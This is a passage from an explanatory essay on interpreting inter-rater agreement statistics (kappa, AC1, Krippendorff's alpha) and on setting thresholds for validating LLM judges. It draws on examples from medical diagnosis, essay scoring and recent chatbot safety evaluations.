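Agreement on the New Orleans diagnoses can be "fair", "moderate" or "substantial", depending on the weights. The first Winnipeg value lies between 0.20, the top of "slight", and 0.21, the bottom of "fair", so it is "fair" only after rounding.

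The last row comes from Landis and Koch, who computed kappa under four increasingly lenient sets of weights for disagreements between neighboring classes. In their summary, they used the words "moderate" and "substantial" only for results under the most lenient set, which they called a relatively relaxed criterion. But they concluded overall that the two neurologists' diagnostic criteria were not very distinct in use.

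Later writers mostly used the labels without repeating the caution. According to the systematic review *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, most studies in that field interpret kappa with the Landis–Koch scale, even though its creators had called it arbitrary. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* credits Landis and Koch with recommending the scale to practitioners as a useful guideline, but their 1977 paper contains no such recommendation.

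### Why the labels make a poor gate

An evaluator could use the scale as an agreement gate by stating in advance that the ranking will be published only if agreement is at least "substantial", meaning a kappa of 0.61 or higher. The evaluator would still have to explain why 0.61 is high enough for this ranking, and that explanation would have to come from outside the 1977 paper.

One reason is that the scale takes no account of what an error costs. Suppose people review 100 chatbot responses and find 20 of them unsafe, and two LLM judges then check the same responses:

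| Judge | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 90% | 0.615 |
| Y | 20 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 84% | 0.615 |

Both judges have "substantial" agreement with the human reviewers, but judge X misses half of the unsafe responses. If a person will review every flagged response, judge Y is useful because it catches every unsafe response and adds 16 unnecessary checks. An evaluator who cares about missing unsafe responses should set a minimum for the share a judge catches instead of a minimum kappa.

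The scale also applies the same labels to coefficients that behave very differently. The earlier judges who were always one point apart would have "poor" agreement on unweighted kappa, "fair" on linear kappa and "substantial" on quadratic kappa. The gap can be even wider with Gwet's AC1, which subtracts very little for chance when one category dominates. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing avoidant personality disorder had a kappa of 0, which is the bottom of "slight" on the Landis–Koch scale, and an AC1 of 0.858, which is "almost perfect".

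### Equally accurate observers with different labels

Even with a single coefficient, the label depends on the number of categories. Roger Bakeman, a psychologist who studies how observers code behavior, has long argued that no value of kappa is acceptable in every study. His *KappaAcc* (2022) describes a program that uses a model Gardner published in 1995 to estimate accuracy, the probability that an observer assigns the correct code, from kappa.

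The model is simple when all K codes are equally common and both observers have the same accuracy, a. They match if both are right, which has probability a², or if both choose the same wrong code. If errors are spread evenly over the other codes, the second probability is (1 − a)²/(K − 1). Chance agreement is 1/K. Putting these into the formula for kappa and simplifying gives

κ = [(Ka − 1) / (K − 1)]²

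For observers who are 85% accurate:

| Number of codes | Kappa | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | Moderate |
| 3 | 0.60 | Moderate |
| 5 | 0.66 | Substantial |
| 10 | 0.69 | Substantial |

The observers are equally accurate in every row. To reach a kappa of 0.61, they would need to be 89% accurate with two codes but only about 82% accurate with five. Under this model, observers with 85% accuracy can't earn "almost perfect" with any number of codes, because their kappa never exceeds 0.85², or 0.72.

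The balance between the categories can also change the label, which is known as the prevalence effect. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a study in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Both said yes for 52 of those 53, and kappa was 0.18, or "slight". If the 53 matches were split almost evenly between yes and no, kappa would be 0.77, or "substantial".

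Bakeman reports that balance between codes matters much less when there are more than five, but heavily skewed scores can still lower kappa on a five-level rubric. If 80% of outputs deserve a 5 and the rest are spread evenly over the other levels, two judges with 85% accuracy have an unweighted kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.66 if all five levels were equally common. The label drops from "substantial" to "moderate" because the models under evaluation produce mostly top-scoring outputs, even though the judges are just as accurate.

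Bakeman recommends that researchers consider whether observers are accurate enough instead of whether kappa is large enough. In his example, two observers made 120 judgments with five codes and had a kappa of 0.61, which is labeled "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. By his program's estimate, observers would need to be 82% accurate to produce that kappa. He describes this accuracy as somewhat below a target of 85%.

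Accuracy is easier to interpret than kappa, and an evaluator can relate it to the consequences of mistakes. But the estimate assumes that the observers make their errors independently. Two judges that always made the same mistakes would have a kappa of 1, and the program would estimate their accuracy at 100%. Because LLM judges often share errors, the program will probably overestimate their accuracy. The assumption that wrong codes are equally likely is also unrealistic for an ordinal rubric. If the correct score is 4, a judge that gets it wrong is much more likely to give a 3 or a 5 than a 1.

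### Fleiss's and Altman's scales

Other statisticians have proposed their own scales. The best known are Fleiss's, from 1981, and the one in Douglas Altman's 1991 textbook of medical statistics.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00 | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor | Poor |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Fair to good |
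| 0.61–0.75 | Substantial | Good | Fair to good |
| 0.76–0.80 | Substantial | Good | Excellent |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

Altman's scale is essentially the Landis–Koch scale with plainer words and the two lowest bands merged. Fleiss's scale differs more. A kappa of 0.30 is "fair" on the Landis–Koch scale but "poor" on Fleiss's, where "fair" starts at about the point where the Landis–Koch "fair" ends. The two weighted kappas in *ERRORQUAKE*, 0.285 and 0.374, would both be "poor" on Fleiss's scale.

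Gwet, in *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a chapter of his handbook on rater agreement, calls Fleiss's scale bad because its middle band is too wide to be helpful. He argues that a reliability of 0.75 may be acceptable but very few people would accept 0.40, and the scale puts both in the same band. Bakeman describes a version that avoids this problem by splitting the band at 0.60 into "fair" and "good". He still finds the scale unconvincing because its definitions have no persuasive rationale and ignore the number of codes.

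One argument for the labels is that they give researchers a shared vocabulary. Few readers have a feel for what a kappa of 0.45 means, but from "moderate" they can gather roughly where it lies between chance and perfect agreement. Gwet reports that researchers with long experience of kappa have found the Landis–Koch scale useful. He accepts both this scale and Altman's, and thinks the choice of scale matters less than how researchers use it.

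This is a reasonable defense of the labels as descriptions, particularly within one study. If the same judges score the same outputs on six dimensions and the evaluator uses one coefficient throughout, calling agreement "substantial" on one dimension and "slight" on another is a convenient way to point out a large difference. The labels are much less useful for comparing studies. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappas can't be compared reliably from one study to another, and converting them to labels doesn't solve that problem.

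### Gwet's 95% rule

Gwet objects to the usual method of reading the label directly from the computed coefficient, because it ignores sampling error. A kappa of 0.50 is "moderate" on the Landis–Koch scale however many items it comes from, but with ten items, two raters and two categories, it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. In his simulations, the usual method could describe agreement as "excellent" when the ratings were completely random.

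His repair keeps the scale but changes how the label is assigned. The evaluator uses the coefficient and its standard error to calculate the probability that the true value lies in each band, then adds up these probabilities from the top band down. The label is the first band at which the running total exceeds 95%.

The variances in the 1977 paper make it possible to try this on the original data. Unweighted kappa has a standard error of 0.050 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.079 for the New Orleans patients. If the sampling errors are roughly normal, the running totals are:

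| Label | Winnipeg (0.208) | New Orleans (0.297) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0% | 0% |
| Substantial or better | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate or better | 0% | 9% |
| Fair or better | 56% | 89% |
| Slight or better | 100% | 100% |

Both kappas fall from "fair" to "slight". The labels that Landis and Koch used in their conclusions are better supported. Under the lenient weights, the probability of "moderate" or better agreement in Winnipeg is above 99%, and that of "substantial" or better agreement in New Orleans is about 98%.

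A quicker way to get the same answer is to subtract 1.645 standard errors from the coefficient and look up the label for the result. For New Orleans, this gives 0.297 − 0.129 = 0.168, which is "slight". The rule therefore applies the scale to a lower confidence limit instead of the estimate.

Gwet's rule is a clear improvement on the plain scale, and researchers outside statistics have adopted it. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* reports agreement among groups of stakeholders using both the plain scale and Gwet's rule, and notes that the rule can give a more conservative label.

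But the rule accounts only for sampling error, and the boundaries are still arbitrary. If the estimates stayed the same, about 120 patients would be enough to establish "fair" agreement in New Orleans. Winnipeg would need about 16,000 because its kappa is so close to the 0.20 boundary. The difference between a kappa of 0.208 and one of 0.199 could not matter to anyone using the diagnoses.

Gwet's rule also can't correct for an unsuitable coefficient. In an earlier example, two judges that assigned 5s and 4s at random in a 95-to-5 ratio had an expected quadratic AC2 of 0.99. With 100 outputs, its standard error would be tiny, so the rule would label their agreement "almost perfect". The same problem could arise in the medical-device study, which used quadratic AC2 with the Landis–Koch bands.

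### A jury for psychosis safety

Papers on LLM judges have adopted the labels, usually without the 95% rule. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people with psychosis. They adapted 16 messages from published clinical cases, collected responses from four models, and wrote seven yes-or-no criteria with the help of clinicians. Two of the criteria are whether the response fails to suggest professional help and whether it embellishes the user's delusion.

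Two people each made 448 judgments, scoring all 64 responses on seven criteria, and then settled their disagreements to form a consensus. Three LLM judges scored the same responses. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for a jury that took the majority vote of the three. Reese and colleagues call agreement with the humans "substantial" for Gemini, Qwen and the jury and "moderate" for Kimi, and they conclude that LLM judges could be a viable method for this kind of evaluation.

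They cite Landis and Koch for the scale, but their version begins with "no agreement" and "none to slight" instead of "poor" and "slight". They also call the kappa of 0.80 between their two human raters "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in others. On the 1977 scale, 0.80 is the top of "substantial". Gwet's rule would also give "substantial", since an estimate of exactly 0.80 leaves only about an even chance that the true value is higher.

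Using one label for all seven criteria is a more serious problem than the wording, because it hides large differences between them. The jury's kappa was 0.97 for failing to suggest professional help but only 0.34 for embellishing a delusion, which covers some of the most dangerous responses. In one case, a user believed that hostile forces were trying to take his powers, and Llama advised him to build a protective barrier. If an evaluator wants to publish how often each model embellishes delusions, the relevant label is "fair".

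Pooling the criteria probably also raises the overall kappa. If the answer is usually yes for one criterion and usually no for another, a judge can match the humans fairly often just by learning the usual answer for each. The average of the seven separate kappas would be a better summary, and reporting all seven would be better still.

Each of those values is based on only 64 responses. If yes and no were equally common, a kappa of 0.34 would have a standard error of about 0.12, and the label under Gwet's rule would drop from "fair" to "slight". Even that standard error is optimistic, because the responses are replies to only 16 different messages and so are not fully independent.

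Reese and colleagues attribute the low agreement on this criterion to its abstract wording, plan to reduce the ambiguity and acknowledge the small sample. But they set no minimum agreement for a criterion, so the 0.34 did not affect whether the jury's scores on that criterion counted.

### "Substantial" agreement on goal displacement

The label can also change with the coefficient, as it does in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026). The paper introduces a benchmark for what it calls goal displacement, in which a chatbot offers warmth and reassurance in place of the practical help the user asked for. A rater imagines deleting all the purely supportive sentences and scores the answer from 0 to 3 based on how much is left. A score of 2 or 3 counts as displaced.

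People scored all the responses in the main comparison of 18 models. For a further experiment on how training affects displacement, two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored 1,610 responses from seven versions of small open models. This is how well the judges agreed:

| Coefficient | Scores compared | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic kappa | 0 to 3 | 0.593 | Moderate |
| Unweighted kappa | Displaced or not | 0.549 | Moderate |
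| AC1 | Displaced or not | 0.718 | Substantial |

Ariel and Laban report all three values but label only the AC1. They then say that the experiment's findings rest on an outcome "where judge agreement is substantial", although both kappas would have been labelled "moderate".

They discount kappa because the scores are skewed. GPT-4.1 called 30.9% of the responses displaced and Kimi-K2 called 20.4% displaced, which they say mechanically suppresses kappa. This is only partly right. The relative rarity of displacement does lower kappa. Their figures imply that the judges agreed on about 83% of the responses, and the same rate of agreement would have given a kappa of 0.65 if displaced responses had made up half of the total. But the difference between 30.9% and 20.4% doesn't lower it. With the same rate of agreement and equal totals for both judges, kappa would have been 0.54, slightly lower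 than it was.

That difference is a real disagreement about what counts as displaced. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 labeled about 14% of the responses displaced when Kimi-K2 did not, and that the reverse happened for about 3.5%. Kimi-K2 labeled only 55% of the responses that GPT-4.1 labeled displaced the same way. An evaluator who wants to publish the rate of displacement needs to know this, and can't learn it from the label "substantial".

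The results for individual models show how far the two coefficients can diverge:

| Model | Kappa | Label | AC1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.484 | Moderate | 0.869 | Almost perfect |
| OLMo-2 7B, before fine-tuning | 0.462 | Moderate | 0.453 | Moderate |

The judges' agreement was about the same for both models when measured by kappa, but nearly twice as high for Mistral when measured by AC1. The models differed mainly in how often their responses were displaced, which was 6.5% for Mistral and 35.2% for the untuned OLMo-2 by the judges' averaged scores. The judges may have been no better at recognizing displacement in Mistral's responses than in OLMo-2's.

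The experiment's main finding may still be right. The judges' scores showed displacement in OLMo-2 falling from 28.5% to 7.7% on the scenarios designed to provoke it, after direct preference optimization, a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Ariel and Laban also scored a sample of the responses themselves, and the share of OLMo-2 responses they marked as displaced fell at the same stage, from 40% to 24% in one author's scores and from 44% to 12% in the other's. With only 25 responses per version, the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but this check supports the finding much more directly than a label for the judges' agreement does.

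## Setting a threshold and testing the panel against it

Krippendorff bases the minimum acceptable alpha on the harm that wrong conclusions would do. When nobody can estimate that harm, he treats 0.800 as the customary minimum in his textbook *Content Analysis* and allows only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, summarizes his 2019 edition and advises researchers to reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and to set a stricter minimum than usual if the results could put someone's life at risk.

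### Deriving a minimum from the cost of an error

An evaluator who wants to publish a ranking can sometimes calculate a minimum instead of relying on custom. Suppose one judge scores n outputs from each of two models. The outputs of each model vary in true quality with a standard deviation of one point, and the better model's average is 0.3 points higher. If the judge's errors are independent, the lowest reliability that keeps the risk of the wrong order within a chosen limit is

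ρ = 2z² / (n × 0.3²)

Here z is 1.28 for a 10% risk, 1.645 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. Interval alpha is roughly equal to this reliability.

| Accepted risk of the wrong order | 100 outputs per model | 200 outputs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1% | Impossible | 0.60 |

With 100 outputs per model, even a perfect judge would leave more than a 1% risk, because the outputs vary. With 200 outputs per model, an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk could use a judge whose agreement is far below 0.667. The same judge would be useless for deciding whether one answer is safe, because the error in a single score can't be averaged out.

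### Where 0.800 came from

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the figure of 0.8 to a remark in the 1980 edition of Krippendorff's textbook. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant if reliability was below 0.8.

The standard formula for measurement error shows how this can happen. If both variables have a reliability of α and the coding errors are independent, the observed correlation is α times the true one. A true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.24 when α is 0.8 and to 0.20 when α is 0.667. With 80 items, a correlation must reach about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level, so this one would be significant only with the more reliable coding. With 200 items, 0.14 is enough, so it would be significant with either. The 0.8 cutoff therefore made sense for studies of a certain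 kind and size, but it has no special status elsewhere.

*Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) urged computational linguists to adopt kappa from content analysis. They also adopted Krippendorff's cutoffs, although he had set them for alpha. Twelve years later, Reidsma and Carletta described 0.8 as a "magical" cutoff that researchers in the field ignored as often as they observed it.

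Used this way, "reliable", "tentative" and "unreliable" are three more labels like those of Landis and Koch. Krippendorff does say what to do with the data in each band, but an evaluator who writes "we required 0.800, following Krippendorff" still hasn't explained why the ranking needs 0.800.

Two coders who tossed coins would have an alpha of zero. With two equally common categories, an alpha of 0.5 means that the coders match on 75% of the items. ATLAS.ti is therefore wrong to interpret an alpha of 0.5 as half the data being coded better than chance, and to compare that result to tossing a coin.

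### Testing alpha against the minimum

An alpha estimated from a sample of outputs has sampling error, so the evaluator also needs to know how likely the true value is to fall below the minimum. Researchers often test instead whether agreement is better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff call that comparison irrelevant to reliability, because the issue is whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable. With two judges and 100 outputs, an alpha of 0.30 would be significantly above zero at the 1% level but still far too low for most purposes.

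Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, uses a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing repeatedly from the data already collected. The program lists every pair of scores that two judges gave to the same output and how much each pair's disagreement lowers alpha. To produce one hypothetical alpha, it starts from 1, draws as many pairs at random as the data contain, and subtracts their amounts.

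Krippendorff suggests repeating this 20,000 times. The middle 95% of the hypothetical alphas gives the confidence interval. The share that falls below the minimum is q, which he describes as the probability of failing to reach the required reliability.

The method doesn't work when alpha is exactly 1, because every draw from perfectly matching scores also matches perfectly. Two judges who agree on ten outputs out of ten would get an interval of zero width, even though ten outputs are weak evidence of how well they agree in general.

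Krippendorff illustrates the test with an observed alpha of 0.850 and a minimum of 0.800. The result depends on the number of outputs. For two judges whose scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard approximation gives:

| Outputs | 95% interval | q |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.751–0.912 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 0.785–0.896 | 0.059 |
| 150 | 0.799–0.889 | 0.027 |
| 200 | 0.807–0.884 | 0.013 |

Under a point-estimate rule, the panel passes in every row because 0.850 is above 0.800. Under a lower-bound rule, the lower end of the interval must reach 0.800, so the panel passes only with 200 outputs. If the evaluator instead requires q to be below 0.05, the panel also passes with 150. The results differ because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the distribution below its lower end, while the test on q allows 5%. If an evaluator specifies only "at the 5% level", the panel could therefore either pass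 or fail with 150 outputs.

The number of outputs needed rises steeply as the observed alpha approaches the minimum. A panel with an observed alpha of 0.85 needs about 110 outputs to bring q below 0.05, but one with an alpha of 0.82 needs about 800.

### Which panels each rule lets through

If we know a panel's true alpha, the same approximation gives the probability that the panel passes a minimum of 0.800 under each of the two rules. Here, the lower-bound rule requires q to be at most 0.05.

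| True alpha | Outputs | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50 | 19% | Under 1% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 4% | Under 1% |
| 0.80 | Any | 50% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 50 | 86% | 29% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 99% | 72% |

With 50 outputs, the point-estimate rule passes an inadequate panel about one time in five. The lower-bound rule hardly ever passes one, but it rejects a good panel about seven times in ten. Like Gwet's 95% rule for labels, it is harder to satisfy when the sample is small.

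The lower-bound rule is appropriate when publishing a bad ranking would do more harm than withholding a good one. But a panel can fail it either because the judges disagree too much or because the evaluator scored too few outputs. If the whole interval is below the minimum, the judges disagree too much. If the minimum lies inside the interval, the evaluator should report the result as inconclusive and may need to score more outputs.

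Hayes and Krippendorff report an alpha of 0.760 for the newspaper ratings mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval of 0.708 to 0.808. For a minimum of 0.800, q was 0.947, which they say would suggest "serious trouble". For a minimum of 0.700, q was only 0.0125.

### Resampling whole outputs

Those figures probably understate the uncertainty, because Hayes and Krippendorff resampled pairs of ratings instead of whole articles. Five judges scoring the same output produce ten pairs. If the output is ambiguous, many of those pairs disagree at once, but a bootstrap that draws pairs separately treats each as independent evidence. In the newspaper data, one article received ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 3, so five of its six pairs disagreed.

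They published the full table of ratings, so the difference can be estimated. Their interval implies a standard error of about 0.026. With whole articles as the sampling unit, it is about 0.049. That figure is for interval alpha, which is almost the same as their ordinal alpha (0.757 against 0.760). The 95% interval then runs from about 0.66 to 0.85, and the probability of falling short of 0.700 rises from about 1% to about 12%, so a panel that passed comfortably would fail at the 5% level.

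Some of the increase comes from the expected disagreement. Krippendorff's method holds it fixed because it is usually more stable, whereas resampling articles also changes the mix of scores from which it is calculated. With the expected disagreement fixed, resampling whole articles still gives a standard error of about 0.039.

An evaluator who wants to generalize to new outputs should therefore draw whole outputs, each with all its judges' scores, and recompute alpha from scratch each time. When several outputs answer the same prompt, it is safer to draw whole prompts. With two judges, each output has only one pair of scores, so the choice between drawing pairs and drawing outputs matters much less.

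### Choosing a sample size in advance

Krippendorff's textbook also has a table of sample sizes, based on a formula by Bloch and Kraemer:

N = 2z² × [(1 + α_min)(3 − α_min) / (4(1 − α_min) p(1 − p)) − α_min]

In this formula, α_min is the minimum alpha, p is the share of items in the category, and z is 1.65 for the 5% level. In ATLAS.ti's example, with two coders and four equally common categories, N is 139 codings for a minimum alpha of 0.800 and 81 for a minimum of 0.667. ATLAS.ti tells users to increase N in proportion to the number of coders, which suggests that it counts each coder's codes separately. If so, 139 codings by two coders would come from about 70 items.

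For a rubric with five equally common levels, the formula gives 164 codings at a minimum agreement of 0.800. If only 5% of outputs deserve a 1, establishing agreement on that level takes 563. LLM judges often give few low scores, so a sample large enough to test the panel overall may be much too small to show that it can recognize bad answers.

The formula is a useful starting point, but it treats each level as a separate category and does not account for how far the panel's agreement is likely to exceed the minimum. The evaluator can get a rough estimate of alpha from a pilot study, then calculate how many outputs are needed to distinguish that estimate from the threshold.

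### Essay-scoring thresholds

When humans have scored some of the same outputs, their agreement offers another way to set a threshold. Testing companies have done this for years with software that grades essays. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), wrote guidelines for programs that work alongside human graders in high-stakes tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate the three main rules:

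- Quadratic kappa, or the correlation, between the program and a human is at least 0.70.
- That kappa is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- The program's average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the humans' average.

The argument for a threshold of 0.70 is that a program that reaches it accounts for about half of the variance in the human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. This holds for a correlation, but it holds for quadratic kappa only when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread.

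It also understates how well the program does, because one human's score contains errors that no program could predict. Casabianca and colleagues correct for this by dividing the program's correlation with a human by the square root of the correlation between two humans. If the program's correlation with a human is 0.70 and the correlation between two humans is 0.75, the program's correlation with the average score that many humans would give is 0.81, which accounts for 65% of the variance in that average.

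A threshold of 0.70 alone would be too lenient on easy tasks, so a second limit restricts how far the program's kappa with a human can fall below the kappa between two humans. A program with a kappa of 0.72 would fail if two humans reached 0.85 on the same essays. The limit on the difference between the program's average score and the human average catches a program that ranks essays well but grades them too harshly.

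Doewes and colleagues add a detail that can decide close cases: the 0.70 applies after normal rounding, so 0.695 passes.

Casabianca and colleagues also mention a test item for which kappa was 0.86 and the average scores were almost equal. Yet the program's scores reduced the error in predicting the human "true score", the average over many graders, by only 25%. If both figures came from the same scores and responses, and the program's and humans' scores were equally spread out, the reduction would be at least 72%. The figures may therefore come from different versions of the scores, such as rounded and unrounded ones. An evaluator who sets a threshold should specify which version it applies to.

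The 0.70 threshold does not automatically carry over to agreement between LLM judges, because its justification depends on human scores being the standard. Two LLM judges can have a kappa of 0.85 with each other but 0.50 with humans, and then the claim that they explain half of the variance in human scores no longer applies.

### The alternative annotator test

A fixed kappa threshold also doesn't directly show whether an LLM judge could replace a human. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this. It needs at least three humans to score perhaps 50 to 100 items that the LLM also scores.

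The evaluator sets aside one human, say Anna, and checks for each item whether Anna or the LLM came closer to the remaining humans' judgments. For numerical scores, the evaluator measures closeness by root mean squared distance. Suppose that over 100 items the LLM is closer on 25, Anna is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. The LLM is then at least as good as Anna on 70% of the items, and Anna is at least as good as the LLM on 75%.

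To win the comparison, the LLM has to do significantly better than Anna's 75% minus a margin, ε, that represents the savings from not hiring a human. With ε = 0.2, the target is 55%, and the LLM wins with a p-value of 0.023 on a paired t-test. With ε = 0.1, the p-value is 0.25, and the LLM doesn't win.

The evaluator repeats this for every human and uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to correct the p-values for multiple comparisons. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the humans.

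Under the correction, one p-value can change the result of every comparison. With three humans and p-values of 0.015, 0.020 and 0.023, the LLM wins all three comparisons. If the last value were 0.20, it would win none, because the correction sets a stricter limit when the LLM wins fewer comparisons.

The margin matters even more. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. Nearly every model they plotted passed in nearly every case when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend a margin of 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money.

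This reasoning conflicts with Krippendorff's. Evaluators hire experts mostly for difficult or consequential work, so the recommended margin is largest where mistakes are likely to do the most harm. However, Calderon and colleagues list the harm from mistakes among the possible reasons for choosing a margin, and they accept any value the researcher can justify. A medical evaluator would have good reason to choose a margin below 0.2.

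Skewed scores can also make the test misleading. In SummEval, a dataset of summaries with expert ratings, the humans gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B, a small model whose scores were similarly skewed, matched or beat a randomly chosen human with probability 0.87 and passed on that dimension. Other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time, and their probability was about 0.45. Over the whole dataset, Mistral's correlation with the humans was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues see the result as a real form of alignment that correlation misses, though they propose an adjustment for imbalanced scores. When the scores are used for ranking, passing the test has the same weakness as a high AC1, since a judge that gives almost everything a 5 can pass.

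### Comparing mixed panels with human panels

The alternative annotator test compares the LLM with one identified person at a time, so it suits datasets in which the same people score all the items. Many datasets divide the scoring among a large pool of people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparison with one based on alpha. Its program draws whole items at random, picks three human scores for each, and computes alpha. It then swaps one of the three scores for the LLM's and computes alpha again.

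The LLM passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the loss in alpha is smaller than a tenth of the humans' disagreement, 1 − α. This limit is stricter when the humans agree more closely. The mixed panel must lose less than 0.04 if the human alpha is 0.60, and less than 0.01 if it is 0.90.

Omar and colleagues calibrated the one-tenth figure on simulated data with known correct labels. With 100 items, 88% of the simulated LLMs that were more accurate than the humans passed the test, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Results were similar on one real dataset, of photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

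Judges prompted to reason step by step passed in 71 of 201 cases across 20 datasets and 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 95.

When humans barely agree, the limit becomes so loose that an LLM can pass by guessing. In the simulations, this started when the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They describe 0.2 as "fair", but the simulations justify the cutoff much better than that label does.

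### Patterns in the disagreement

These thresholds are all based on how much raters disagree, but Reidsma and Carletta argue that the pattern of disagreement matters more. They simulated 3,000 items with known labels, added coding errors to produce kappas from 0 to 1, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. They then tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the flawed labels and once against the correct ones.

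When the errors were random, the network learned well even from data with a low kappa, and its true accuracy was higher than its accuracy on the flawed labels. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy because the test labels contained the same mistake. This overestimate occurred only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the real relationship in the data was very strong, but it could occur even above 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

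The same problem can affect a ranking. Suppose two models, P and Q, are equally good, and the quality of their outputs has a standard deviation of one point. Judge A scores every output correctly. If judge B makes random errors with a variance of 0.5, quadratic kappa is 2/(1 + 1.5) = 0.80. If B instead scores Q correctly but adds a point to everything from P, quadratic kappa is 2/(1 + 1.25 + 0.25), which is also 0.80. Any kappa threshold would therefore accept both panels or reject both, even though the panel's average puts P half a point ahead in the second case and ties the models, apart from sampling error, in the first.

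Krippendorff would largely agree. In his 1980 remark he assumed that disagreement was random, and he told analysts to look for structure in it. Reidsma and Carletta quote his *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), where he advises testing reliability for the "distinctions that matter" and running experiments on how unreliable data affect the conclusions. Their objection therefore applies mainly to people who treat 0.8 as a guarantee.

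A minimum level of agreement is still useful, because random errors do more harm to a ranking than to a neural network trained on thousands of examples. With 100 outputs per model, noise alone can put two models in the wrong order. The evaluator needs a threshold to guard against that and a separate check for patterns in the errors.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether their labels are related. This doesn't work well on a five-level rubric, where most disagreements are small, so the scores will be related anyway. A better check is to subtract one judge's score from the other's and see whether the average difference varies with the model, the length of the answer or the type of task. In the example, B's scores exceed A's by one point on average for P and by zero for Q. Evaluators should also recompute the ranking with each judge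 alone. Neither check can reveal a bias that all the judges share, because a shared bias produces no disagreement.

### Thresholds in recent evaluations

A high alpha needs as much explanation as a low one. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated how 49 models respond to people who want emotional support. Judges from five model families scored a sample of 297 conversations. Huang and colleagues report an ordinal alpha of 0.91 across the panel, which they present as part of a reliability certificate that requires no human ratings.

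Huang and colleagues report an alpha of 0.91, well above 0.800, but they also report correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 for the individual judges and about 0.84 for the five together. If the lower figures describe agreement on single conversations, the 0.91 can't describe the same scores, because judges with an alpha that high would correlate at around 0.9. It more likely refers to averages for each model, which would support a claim about the ranking of models but not about how well any one conversation went. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates don't replace a human pilot study with the same rubric. On existing human conversations, the scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40, and at 0.15 on a measure that handles ties better.

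*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a protocol whose rules vary with the level of risk. An LLM judge would grade AI advice to professionals as high, medium or low on how well it follows the applicable policy and how well the evidence supports it. Linear weighted kappa between the judge and human experts must be at least 0.61 before anyone uses the grades.

The threshold is the bottom of Landis and Koch's "substantial" band, but Tempest-Walters also gives reasons for it. With lower agreement, the judge would flag so many outputs wrongly that experts would stop trusting it. A much higher minimum would require more agreement than experts usually reach with one another. These are the right kinds of reasons, but they would support 0.55 or 0.65 about equally well. A pilot study that counted the wrong flags at different levels of agreement could narrow the range.

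For high-risk cases, the protocol sets a higher threshold and applies it to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. These cases are the rarest, so the study needs to deliberately collect enough of them. If the threshold were 0.70 and the true agreement 0.80, the approximation used earlier for alpha suggests that a judge would need about 150 high-risk cases for an 80% chance of passing. With 50, it would usually fail even though its true agreement is above the threshold.

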